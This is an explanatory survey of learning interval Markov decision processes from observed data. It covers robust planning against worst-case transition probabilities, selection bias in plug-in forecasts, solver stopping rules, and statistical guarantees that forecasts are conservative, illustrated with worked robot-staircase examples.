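# Learning interval Markov decision processes from data, and whether robust policies predict their own performance conservatively

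## The problem of a policy that predicts its own performance

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. At each step, an agent observes the system's current state and picks an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. MDPs were developed in operations research in the 1950s and are now also used in economics, ecology, engineering and artificial intelligence. Given all the probabilities, a computer can find the best rule for choosing actions and calculate how well that rule will do.

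In most applications, the transition probabilities are unknown and must be estimated from a limited number of observed runs, so the calculated performance inherits the errors of the estimates. One response is to use an interval MDP, which replaces each unknown probability with a range. A planner then looks for the policy that performs best under the least favourable probabilities in those ranges. The worst-case result also serves as a forecast, which actual performance will hopefully match or exceed. Whether it does depends mostly on how the ranges were obtained.

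### A robot on five steps

Suppose a delivery robot is at the foot of a five-step staircase. It climbs each step with probability 0.8. If it fails on any step, it falls and the run ends. It can instead take an old lift, which reaches the top with probability 0.4 and otherwise strands the robot.

An MDP is a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R): a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. The robot has seven states (the ground, the five steps, and "failed") and two actions, climb and ride, but ride is available only on the ground. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ is P(s, a, s′), so P(ground, climb, step 1) = 0.8. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded run, such as (ground, climb, step 1, climb, step 2, climb, failed).

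*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) covers two kinds of goal that recur in this field. A reachability goal is to maximize or minimize the probability of ever reaching a set of target states. An expected-reward goal is to maximize the expected total reward, or minimize the expected total cost, that the agent accumulates before reaching a target state. The robot's goal is to reach the top. It succeeds with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 by climbing and 0.4 by riding, so the best policy is to ride.

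The robot's owner knows about the lift but not about the 0.8. She sends the robot up the stairs twenty times and keeps a tally. Since the next state depends only on the current state and action, every attempt at a step is a separate experiment, however the robot got there. All the information about the probabilities therefore sits in two sets of counts: how often the robot tried action a in state s, and how often s′ followed. Suppose the runs go rather well:

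| Step | Attempts | Successes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |

The plug-in method plans as if these frequencies were the true probabilities. Each frequency is a point estimate, a single number with no range around it. The five frequencies multiply to exactly 10/20 = 0.5, which is higher than the lift's 0.4, so the planner sends the robot up the stairs and predicts that it will succeed half the time. The true success rate is about one in three. At that rate, ten or more successes in twenty runs occur by chance about one time in twelve.

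Averaged over all possible samples, the plug-in estimate for the stairs is correct, because it is the fraction of runs that reached the top. The bias arises because the planner chooses the action with the highest estimate. With twenty runs and a lift at 0.4, it prefers the stairs only after nine or more successes, so whenever it picks the stairs it forecasts at least 0.45, which is always too high. Larger problems offer more actions to choose between, and so more chances for an overestimate to be selected. In the experiments of Suilen and colleagues, point estimates were the most prone to forecasts that the policy failed to meet.

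### Randomness, ignorance and intervals

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that the plug-in method conflates. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself. Even an owner who knew the 0.8 exactly could not say whether the next climb would succeed, and more data would not help her. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, here about the 0.8, and it shrinks as observations come in. A point estimate represents only the aleatoric uncertainty, so the planner uses 0.9 whether the data contain 18 successes in 20 attempts or 1,800 in 2,000.

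An interval gives the range of an unknown value without assigning probabilities to the values within it. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. If an engineer has no information about which masses in that range are more likely, nothing justifies assigning probabilities to them. (Bayesian methods do assign them, and some techniques for learning intervals borrow from those methods.) An interval MDP uses intervals for the transition probabilities, so it represents ignorance about how likely each random transition is.

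An interval MDP has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary MDP, but its transition function gives an interval [l, u] for each uncertain transition. It represents the set 𝒫 of all transition functions whose probabilities lie inside the intervals and sum to one for each state and action. The requirement that probabilities sum to one can rule out part of an interval. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with probability in [0.5, 0.8] and to another with probability in [0.2, 0.4]. The probability of reaching the first state must be at least 0.6, because the probability of reaching the second is at most 0.4.

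*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), traces the idea to interval Markov chains in formal verification and bounded-parameter MDPs in AI. As a result, authors use "uncertain MDP" and "robust MDP" inconsistently, often for an interval MDP and often for something broader. Most describe planning as a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent, "nature", picks the probabilities from 𝒫 that hurt the agent most.

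Write V(π, P) for the value of policy π under transition function P, and P* for the transition function of the true MDP, the environment in which the agent really acts. For a goal to maximise:

- The **robust value** of π is its worst case, min V(π, P) over all P in 𝒫.
- The **robust policy** is the policy with the highest robust value. (Planners find it with a modified form of the ordinary algorithms for MDPs.)
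- The **true value** of π is V(π, P*).
- The **estimation error** is the robust value minus the true value.

A forecast is conservative if it is no better than the true value. When the goal is to maximise a value, this means the estimation error is zero or negative.

In the stairs example, if the owner learns the interval [0.7, 0.95] for every step, the worst case for climbing is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168. The robust policy takes the lift and forecasts 0.4, and both the choice and the forecast are correct. If the lift is out of service and the robot has to climb, the forecast is 0.168 and the true value is 0.328. The error is −0.160, so the robot does about twice as well as forecast.

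The minimum of a quantity over a set cannot exceed its value at any member of the set, so if P* lies in 𝒫, the robust value of every policy is at or below its true value. If P* lies outside 𝒫, the robust value can exceed the true value, because the worst case is taken only over models within the intervals. Had the owner been overconfident and used [0.85, 0.95], the robust value of climbing would be 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.444, the robust policy would climb, and the error would be +0.116.

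A forecast is conservative if every interval contains the true probability, but it can also be conservative when some intervals don't. Suppose the interval for one step is [0.82, 0.95], which excludes the true probability of 0.8, while the intervals for the other four steps have lower bounds of 0.7. The robust value of climbing is then about 0.197, still well below the true value of 0.328, because the four low bounds more than offset the one that is too high. Conservative forecasts in an experiment therefore do not prove that the intervals were right.

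Can data ever settle that P* lies in 𝒫? Not with certainty. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, use a die: even if it shows the same face a million times running, there is a minuscule chance that it is fair and the sample was freakish. The most that data can support is a statement that holds with high probability. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, put the target in one formula. A return estimate ρ̃(π) is *safe* with probability 1 − δ if

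Pr[ ρ̃(π) ≤ V(π, P*) ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the failure probability that the user will tolerate. What exactly is random in this formula differs between schools. For a frequentist it is the data, and for a Bayesian it is the true MDP given the data. Either way, the burden falls on the method that turns counts into intervals.

### How good is the policy, and how honest is the forecast?

Suilen and colleagues score every learning method on how well its robust policy performs in the true MDP and how far the policy's forecast is above or below that performance. The same two measures apply to each method since.

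The method that picks the better policy can also give the worse forecast. If the lift's success probability is 0.3 instead, climbing the stairs (0.328) is the better choice. After the lucky sample, the plug-in method correctly picks the stairs but forecasts a badly inflated 0.5. The robust planner, with intervals [0.7, 0.95], compares a worst case of 0.168 for the stairs with 0.3 for the lift and takes the lift. Its forecast is exact, but its policy gives the owner about three fewer successful deliveries in a hundred than the stairs would. Whether the accurate forecast justifies the lost deliveries depends on how she uses it.

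People often decide whether to use a policy based on its predicted performance. Petrik and Russell consider settings such as medicine and agriculture, where trying out a policy is slow or expensive and the planner has only a fixed record of past decisions. If a safe estimate is low, the people responsible know that the new policy may do badly, and they can gather more data or keep their current policy. They lose that warning if the estimate is inflated. This is why Suilen and colleagues want errors close to zero but do not accept positive ones.

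A forecast should also be as high as possible without exceeding the true success probability. A method that always forecasts zero never overestimates, but its forecasts are uninformative. Interval methods start close to this extreme. In their experiments, Suilen and colleagues give every uncertain transition the interval [0.0001, 0.9999] before any data arrive, which would produce a forecast of 10⁻²⁰ on the staircase. The forecast has to rise as data accumulate, and methods differ in how fast it does. Petrik and Russell argue that the standard statistical methods produce sets of probabilities so wide that the resulting policies are too conservative to be practical.

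A conservative forecast lies below the true value only when the agent maximises. Suppose a failed step sends the robot back to the ground instead of ending the run, and the owner wants to minimise the expected number of attempts before it reaches the top. With success probability p at each step, this number is (p⁻⁵ − 1)/(1 − p), or about 10.3 for the true value p = 0.8. The worst case is now the largest expected number of attempts, which is 16.5, at the lower end of the interval, p = 0.7. The estimation error is +6.2, and the forecast is conservative because the robot needs fewer attempts than forecast. A forecast of 6.9, which corresponds to p = 0.9, has a negative error and is misleading.

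| Goal | Robust value of a policy | Conservative when the error is | Misleading when the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise probability or reward | lowest value in the set | zero or negative | positive |
| Minimise cost | highest cost in the set | zero or positive | negative |

Suilen and colleagues label the two cases MaxMin and MinMax, where the first word gives the agent's aim and the second nature's. The distinction matters in practice because benchmark collections mix the two. Their own includes a 30-state chain, similar to the restarting staircase but longer, in which the agent minimises cost. The rule that a positive error is bad is reversed there.

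### Knowing which transitions exist

So far the owner has known the layout but not the probabilities. She knows that a climb from step 2 can end only on step 3 or in failure. Almost all the work on learned interval MDPs assumes known support, meaning that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Suilen and colleagues state this as their first assumption. Transitions with probability 0 or 1 in the true MDP have the same probability in the learned model, and every other transition gets an interval whose lower end is above zero.

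*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) uses a two-state example to show how much this apparent technicality matters. In one version, the system stays in the first state forever. In the other, it moves to the second state with some tiny probability ε at each step. Their transition probabilities differ by only ε, yet the chance of eventually reaching the second state is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second, however small ε is.

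Suppose the staircase has a jammed door at the top that the robot can push as often as it likes. If each push has one chance in a thousand of opening the door, the robot is certain to get through eventually, but if the door is welded shut, it never will. A hundred failed pushes hardly distinguish these cases, since they would occur about 90% of the time even with the door that opens. Intervals do not solve the problem, because the robust value depends on whether the interval includes zero. If the interval for the push is [0, 0.01], the worst case is a probability of 0 and the robust value is 0; if it is [0.0001, 0.01], the robust value is 1.

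When the set of possible transitions stays fixed, a policy's value changes continuously with the transition probabilities. Chatterjee proves that if no transition probability changes by more than ε and the smallest positive one is η, the value changes by at most (1 + ε/η)^(2|S|) − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This bound implies continuity but is too loose to be useful for much else. For the seven-state staircase with ε = 0.01 and η = 0.2, the bound is 0.98, but raising every success probability from 0.8 to 0.81 changes the value by only 0.02.

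Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, offer the intuition that adding or removing a transition can change which states are reachable, and therefore the long-run behaviour of the whole system.

*The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains why an agent unsure of the layout can't play safe by giving every conceivable transition a small positive probability. In the resulting model, every state is reachable from every other, so every policy reaches the target with probability 1. A robot lying at the foot of the stairs would eventually end up at the top, and the choice between stairs and lift would no longer matter.

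Small errors in the estimated probabilities matter less when the goal has a time limit. If the robot has only a hundred pushes, the door that opens one time in a thousand gives it a success probability of about 0.095, and the welded door gives it 0. This difference approaches zero as the chance of opening per push does. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) note in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that simulation can support statistical guarantees for such goals without any knowledge of the system's structure.

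Goals without a time limit require some outside knowledge. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) distinguishes two levels of such knowledge. In the black-box setting, the agent can sample the system and knows only a lower bound p_min on the positive transition probabilities. In the grey-box setting, it also knows how many successors each action has, so it can tell when it has seen them all. Later papers mostly use "grey box" for the slightly stronger assumption that the support is known.

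Daca and colleagues calculate that if every existing transition has probability at least 0.01, about 500 visits to each state in a suspected dead end give 99% confidence that there is no way out. The chance of missing an exit that many times is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that if neither the support nor such a lower bound is known, guarantees for goals without a time limit are impossible in general, because a finite sample cannot rule out a transition of arbitrarily small probability.

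Assuming the support is known is fairly reasonable for designed systems. Chatterjee argues that engineers usually know which variables an action can affect and lack only the probabilities. When they don't know this, an agent can use part of its permitted failure probability δ to learn the support first, then proceed as in the grey-box case. This method depends on the bound p_min being correct. If the owner assumes 0.01 and the staircase has a fault that occurs once in a million attempts, 500 visits will miss it 99.95% of the time, and the stated confidence will not account for this.

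## Planning against the worst case in a set of models (2000 to 2013)

### Why choosing a policy inflates its forecast

In the staircase example, the plug-in method chose the stairs only after a lucky sample, so every forecast it made for them was too high. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, measured the same bias in the records of a mail-order clothing company. Every two or three weeks, the company decided which customers would get a catalogue. In their MDP, a customer's state combines how recently she last bought something, how many items she has bought and their average price. Each has four levels, which makes 64 states. The actions are to mail or not. The reward is the profit on any purchase minus about 65 cents for mailing. Profit that arrives one mailing period later counts for 2% less (a discount factor of 0.98),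 which keeps the total finite although the process never ends.

The data covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. Mannor and colleagues treated the model estimated from all the data as the true MDP. They then split the data at random into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each and estimated a separate model from each part.

They began with a policy fixed in advance, the company's own past mailing policy. Its true value was $28.54, averaged over the states. The 250 plug-in estimates averaged $28.65, with a standard deviation of $0.97. The 11-cent difference is not statistically significant, but a single estimate could easily be off by a dollar or more. An error in the estimated model doesn't average out over many customers, as the luck of individual purchases does, because it affects the forecast for all of them.

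Even a fixed policy's estimated value should have some bias, because the value is not a linear function of the transition probabilities. With transition matrix P, reward vector R and discount factor γ, the value is (I − γP)⁻¹R, and its average over estimates of P differs from its value at the average P. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations of the least-sampled state-action pair that the policy uses. The standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so with a reasonable amount of data it is much larger than the bias.

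The bias became much more serious when the researchers also used the estimates to choose the policy. They computed the best policy for a model estimated from 1% of the data, then evaluated that policy on the rest. The model's forecast for this policy was too high by about 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59, or roughly $2.10. Since the best possible policy beats the company's old one by only $5.05, the overstatement was about two-fifths of the possible gain. With 20% of the data, the forecast was still about 1.6% too high, and the chosen policy fell about 0.9% short of the optimum.

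Mannor and colleagues explain the effect with an MDP that has one state and two actions, both with an average reward of zero. A planner estimates each average from n samples, each with variance 1. Both estimates are unbiased, but the planner reports the larger one, which averages about 0.56/√n. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages about 1.54/√n. In an MDP with many states, the planner makes this kind of choice in every state.

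Their remedy is to choose the policy with one part of the data and evaluate it with another. The planner did not select for the errors in the second part, so the selection bias disappears. However, splitting the data leaves less for choosing the policy, and it does not make a suboptimal policy any better. The forecast is also not conservative, because an unbiased estimate with symmetric errors is too high about half the time, so the company would still have to subtract a margin.

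Robust planning instead avoids the selection effect by using each policy's worst-case value over a set of models as its forecast. If the set contains the true MDP, no policy's forecast is too high, so the planner can compare any number of policies and pick the one with the highest worst-case value.

### Planning with intervals that are simply given

In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (1997; journal version 2000), Givan, Leach and Dean took the intervals as given and worked out how to plan with them. Their model is an interval MDP whose rewards may also have upper and lower bounds. The intervals can express uncertainty, and they also make it possible to shrink a large MDP by merging similar states. If an action leads to the target with probability 0.9 from one merged state and 0.1 from another, the merged model gets the interval [0.1, 0.9]. This interval contains both true probabilities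 by construction, so forecasts from the merged model are certain to be conservative, without any need for statistics.

Their algorithm for evaluating a policy gives each state a range of values instead of just one. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, the journal version, describes this as the tightest range that holds in every MDP the intervals allow. With an interval of [0.7, 0.95] on each of the five steps, the range for climbing the stairs is [0.168, 0.774].

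A planner can rank these ranges pessimistically, by their lower ends, or optimistically, by their upper ends. The pessimistic ranking gives the robust policy, which takes the lift. Under the optimistic ranking, the planner climbs because the upper end for climbing, 0.774, is higher than the lift's 0.4.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, developed the theory for more general sets of distributions. In an earlier short version of their paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui warned that intervals can describe statistical uncertainty very poorly and can lead to very conservative policies. They preferred sets defined by likelihood, which contain every distribution that explains the observed counts well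 enough.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of observations to construct a set that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β. They then look for the policy with the best worst case over that set. The forecast is conservative with probability at least 1 − β, provided the planner solves the worst-case problem correctly.

### The robust Bellman equation

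For an ordinary MDP, planners use the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of its successors. The robust version adds a minimisation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the intervals allow for action a in state s. For each action, nature picks the distribution with the lowest expected value, and the agent takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If the agent minimises a cost, the max and min swap. If the goal is to reach a target, the rewards are zero and the target states have value 1.

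The minimum over p is called the inner problem. With intervals, a planner can solve it by sorting the successors by value. Suppose an action has three possible successors, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, with probability intervals [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.05, 0.3].

1. Give each successor its lower bound. This uses 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.65 of the probability and leaves 0.35.
2. Pour the remainder into the worst successor until it reaches its upper bound. The successor worth 0 can take another 0.25, which leaves 0.10.
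3. Continue with the next worst. The successor worth 0.5 takes the last 0.10 and ends at 0.2.
4. Compute the expected value: 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6.

For the best case, the planner pours in the opposite order:

| Successor's value | Interval | Worst-case probability | Best-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 0.8] | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0 | [0.05, 0.3] | 0.3 | 0.05 |
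| **Expected value** | | **0.6** | **0.875** |

No allowed distribution gives less than 0.6. In any other distribution, some probability could be moved to a worse successor within the bounds, which would lower the expected value. The lower bounds alone would give 0.55, but they add up to only 0.65, so they are not a probability distribution.

Sorting is faster than listing the corners of a set of intervals because there can be exponentially many of them. Meggendorfer and colleagues compared their solver, which uses no such list, with an earlier tool that does. On a model of a 100-by-100 grid, the earlier tool needed 200 seconds to build the game between agent and nature, then hit the 15-minute time limit before solving it. Their solver took 6 seconds. Fast methods also exist for sets of other shapes. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision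 Processes*, solve the inner problem in nearly linear time for sets that limit the total absolute deviation from an estimated distribution.

Robust value iteration applies the equation repeatedly. It starts with value 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, and each sweep updates every state from the values of the previous sweep. On the staircase with intervals [0.7, 0.95] and no lift, the first sweep gives the step below the top a value of 0.7. The second sweep gives the next step down a value of 0.49, and after five sweeps the ground reaches its robust value of 0.168.

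The order in which successors receive the remaining probability depends only on their ranking by value, which is the same whichever state the agent comes from. So for any policy, a single MDP in the set gives the lowest value from all states at once. *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) restates this result, which is a theorem of Givan, Leach and Dean. A policy's robust values in different states therefore all come from the same worst-case MDP.

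The game with nature still needs a rule on whether nature may change the probabilities during a run. They are fixed in the true MDP, so having nature choose once fits the statistics better. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that version of the game hard to solve when there is a time limit, so they let nature choose again at every step. This gives nature more freedom, so the result can be too pessimistic but not too optimistic. They prove that the extra freedom makes no difference for discounted goals without a time limit. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove the same for undiscounted total reward, for intervals and other sets.

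### Rectangular uncertainty

The robust Bellman equation solves a separate inner problem for each state and action. This is correct only if the choice of transition distribution for one state and action does not restrict the choice for another, a property called rectangularity. Interval MDPs are rectangular by definition, since they allow any combination of distributions within the intervals.

In real environments, the transition probabilities at different states are often linked. Suppose a robot has a worn wheel that makes it veer left at any junction with unknown probability x and right otherwise. Its route needs a left turn at one junction and a right turn at the next, so it succeeds with probability x(1 − x). If x lies in [0.3, 0.7], the true success probability is at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An interval MDP treats the two junctions as unrelated, so its worst case can combine x = 0.3 at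 the first with x = 0.7 at the second, which no single wheel could produce. The robust value is therefore 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09.

The forecast of 0.09 is still conservative. Ignoring the link between the junctions adds models to the set and removes none, so the minimum cannot rise. But a planner with an alternative route that succeeds 15% of the time would wrongly choose it. Some later methods keep such links by modelling the shared parameter.

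The survey by Suilen and colleagues also describes an intermediate case, s-rectangular uncertainty, in which the actions within a state may be linked but different states may not. The best policy then depends on whether nature chooses the probabilities before or after it observes the agent's action. Suppose one action succeeds with probability x and the other with probability 1 − x, where x is anywhere in [0.1, 0.9]. If nature chooses x after observing the action, it can limit the agent's chance of success to 0.1. If nature chooses first, the agent can pick an action by tossing a fair coin and succeed half the time whatever x is. The best policy may therefore have to be random when actions are linked, whereas a fixed action in each state is enough in an interval MDP.

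Without any form of rectangularity, the planner cannot work state by state, because the worst choice at one state depends on its consequences at others. The survey credits Wiesemann and colleagues with working out how hard each case is. The general problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The worn wheel example illustrates why the problem is difficult. Suppose there are n robots, each with its own wheel probability xᵢ in [0.1, 0.9] and its own pair of junctions, and one is chosen uniformly at random to make the delivery. The success probability is the average of the terms xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). Each term is at least 0.09, with equality only when xᵢ is 0.1 or 0.9, so nature can reach an average of 0.09 only by choosing one of these two values for every wheel.

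Linear constraints can also link the wheels. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.1 means that at least one of the first three must be a "yes" if all are at their extremes. Checking whether the worst case is 0.09 then means checking whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies all the constraints, which is 0/1 integer programming, a standard NP-complete problem. The agent in this example has no decisions to make, so even evaluating a single fixed policy is hard.

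### When the solver stops too early

Even if the intervals contain the true probabilities, the forecast can fail to be conservative because of how the computer calculates it. Robust value iteration starts from zero and approaches the answer from below. For discounted goals, Nilim and El Ghaoui give a stopping rule that guarantees a chosen precision, since every sweep shrinks the error by at least the discount factor. Wu and Koutsoukos prove that the values also converge for undiscounted reachability goals, but convergence alone does not provide a way to determine when the values are close to the answer.

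Many solvers stop value iteration when the values barely change between sweeps. Suppose that on each trip, a delivery robot has a one in ten million chance of breaking down for good and the same chance of being retired in working order. Otherwise it carries on. The two endings are equally likely, so the chance that it eventually breaks down is 50%. Value iteration starts its estimate of this chance at 0, and the first sweep raises it to 0.0000001. A solver that stops when the change is below one in a million would stop after that sweep and return 0.0000001 instead of 0.5.

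If the goal were to maximise the chance of a working retirement, the same calculation would give 0.0000001, which would be a useless but conservative forecast. For an owner who wants to minimise the chance of a breakdown, a forecast of 0.0000001 is dangerously wrong. Value iteration from below can understate any cost in the same way, and stopping it early turns a correct set of intervals into a misleading forecast.

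Running more sweeps is a poor solution if nobody knows how many are enough. In this example, it takes about 3.5 million sweeps to get halfway to 0.5. Wu and Koutsoukos state that the number of sweeps is polynomial in the size of the model, including the number of bits needed to write down its probabilities. Meggendorfer and colleagues state that it can be exponential. The robot example supports their claim, because making both probabilities ten times smaller adds only three or four bits to each but makes the calculation take ten times as long.

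The problem was already known for ordinary MDPs, where researchers had found that standard implementations of value iteration can return unreliable probabilities. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues address this by computing an upper bound alongside the lower one. Meggendorfer and colleagues extend this idea to robust MDPs. Their solver keeps the exact robust value between the two bounds and stops only when they are within a chosen distance ε of each other. To keep the forecast conservative, a user can report the lower bound for a reward and the upper bound for a cost.

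The upper bound can get stuck above the correct value. Suppose an agent can move back and forth between two rooms indefinitely, or leave and collect a reward of 1. The correct value of both rooms is 1. If the solver starts with an upper bound of 5 for each room, the bounds stay at 5 however many sweeps it runs, because the agent can always move to the other room, whose bound is also 5. Meggendorfer and colleagues find all such loops, called end components, and merge each into a single state without the actions that stay inside it. The agent can then only leave, so the upper bound falls to 1.

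Loops can also lead to a bad policy. Once the lower bound reaches 1 in both rooms, staying and leaving look equally good, but an agent that always stays never collects anything. A solver can avoid this by switching actions only when another is strictly better.

In practice, their implementation guesses an upper bound and checks it. After the loops are merged, a guess is valid if one more sweep does not raise it in any state. For the robot's chance of breaking down, a guess of 0.000001 fails because the next sweep raises it. A guess of 0.500001 passes because the next sweep lowers it slightly.

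Merging loops relies on knowing which transitions have non-zero probability. If nature could remove transitions, it could lock the agent into one part of a loop, and the loop's states would no longer have the same value. Meggendorfer and colleagues have an efficient method for some goals in this case, including maximising total reward. For others, such as minimising total reward, they may have to check exponentially many possible sets of transitions.

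The guarantee added little time on the models they tested. They compared their solver with PRISM, a widely used verification tool that stops when the values barely change, on four interval models with about 20,000 to 217,000 states. Their solver took between 52 and 88 seconds and PRISM between 25 and 111, and each was faster on two of the four. The two also agreed on the values, so PRISM's stopping rule did not lead to wrong values on these models.

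## From counts to intervals with a guarantee (2005 to 2019)

### Optimistic agents

A robust planner uses a set of models to be careful. But in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, researchers first built such sets from data to work out which actions were worth trying.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, Strehl and Littman (2005) analysed an algorithm called MBIE. For each state and action, MBIE records how often each next state followed. It then considers every distribution whose total absolute difference from these frequencies is at most √(2[ln(2^|S| − 2) + ln(1/δ′)]/n), where n is the number of observations and δ′ is the permitted chance that the set misses the true distribution. The agent plans with a Bellman equation that uses the most favourable distribution in each set, whereas the robust version uses the least favourable. Strehl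 and Littman call this the Pangloss assumption, after the optimistic philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide*.

An optimistic agent collects data where the data could change its decision. With the interval [0.7, 0.95] for every step, the optimistic staircase robot prefers the stairs, worth up to 0.774, to the lift, worth 0.4. Either the stairs turn out to be that good, or failures lower the upper ends of the intervals. Once these fall below about 0.833, the stairs are worth less than the lift even at best, and the robot switches to the lift. A robust robot would take the lift from the start and learn nothing more about the stairs. Here the lift is the right choice, but if it worked only 30% of the time, the robust robot would keep taking it forever even though the stairs were better.

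MBIE replans after every step. Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, its policy is more than ε worse than optimal on only a polynomial number of steps. The proof requires every set to contain the true distribution throughout a run that may never end. They therefore cap the total probability that any set misses the true distribution, and divide this allowance among the sets. The set computed after n observations gets a share proportional to 1/n², which keeps the total finite because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

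Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same principle to agents that collect undiscounted rewards indefinitely. Their algorithm, UCRL2, works in episodes:

1. Compute the observed transition frequencies and average rewards from all data so far.
2. Form the set of plausible MDPs. For a state and action with n visits by time t, the total deviation from the observed frequencies may be at most √(14|S| ln(2|A|t/δ)/n). The rewards have a similar margin.
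3. Find a policy and a plausible MDP that together give almost the highest possible average reward.
4. Follow this policy until the visits to some state-action pair during the episode equal its visits before the episode.

Because of the last rule, the agent replans only when some count has doubled, so the number of episodes grows logarithmically with time. The sets limit the total deviation rather than the deviation of each probability, so they do not form an interval MDP, but Jaksch and colleagues note that the planning step is easy to adapt to intervals. This step uses a procedure from Strehl and Littman's *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) that moves as much probability as possible to the best successor and takes it from the worst ones.

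UCRL2's guarantee bounds regret, the reward that the agent misses while learning compared with an optimal policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most 34·D·|S|·√(|A|T ln(T/δ)), where D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps that the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another. The bound grows roughly like √T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. The bound is very loose for small problems. For example, a staircase that returns the robot to the ground after every fall and every delivery, with two ways of climbing each step, has a diameter of about 10.3. An agent earning at most 1 per step can lose at most T, and the bound stays above T for roughly the first 200 million steps.

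The proof depends on the true MDP being in the plausible set. If it is, the best value in the set is at least the true optimum, so the agent loses at most the gap between its optimistic forecast and what it earns. UCRL2's forecasts are therefore too high by design. A robust policy uses the other end of the same range. For any policy π and any set 𝒫 that contains P*,

min over 𝒫 of V(π, P) ≤ V(π, P*) ≤ max over 𝒫 of V(π, P).

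Optimism suits an agent that can collect more data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys later work in which the agent has only a fixed dataset. Pessimism is the usual protection in that setting, and the limiting factor is how well the dataset covers the states that a policy would visit. In this literature, a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee usually means that the learned policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. A guarantee that a policy's forecast is conservative is different, because it can hold even when the policy is far from optimal.

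### Deriving the guarantee

Suppose the robot can take each of the five steps slowly or quickly, and either succeeds or falls each time. This gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 transitions with unknown probabilities. The owner wants a forecast that is too high with probability at most δ = 0.01.

**One transition.** Let p be the true probability of a transition, and suppose that it occurred k times in n independent attempts. Hoeffding's inequality says that

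Pr[ |k/n − p| ≥ c ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nc²).

This holds for every p, so the owner can use it without knowing anything about p. To limit the chance of error to δ_T, she sets the right-hand side equal to δ_T and solves for the half-width:

c = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2n) ).

The interval [k/n − c, k/n + c], cut off at 0 and 1, then contains p with probability at least 1 − δ_T.

With m unknown transitions, the owner lets each interval miss its true probability with a chance of at most δ_T = δ/m. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any interval misses is at most m × δ/m = δ. The bound doesn't require the events to be independent. This matters because a slow climb's success and failure frequencies always add up to one, so overestimating one means underestimating the other.

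If every interval contains its true probability, P* is one of the models that the interval MDP allows, because the true probabilities also sum to one for each state and action. Hence P* lies in 𝒫 with probability at least 1 − δ.

**The forecast.** Whenever P* lies in 𝒫, the minimum over 𝒫 cannot exceed the value at P*. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

robust value of π ≤ true value of π, for every policy π at once.

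The bound holds for every policy at once because whether P* lies in 𝒫 does not depend on the policy. It therefore also covers a policy chosen after seeing the data, which protects the planner from the selection effect that makes plug-in forecasts unreliable. Petrik and Russell prove the bound in this form for discounted rewards.

A separate bound for each policy would not give this protection. If the owner computes a 99% lower bound on the value of each of 1,000 policies, up to ten bounds may be wrong on average. Choosing the policy with the highest bound then favors policies whose bounds are too high.

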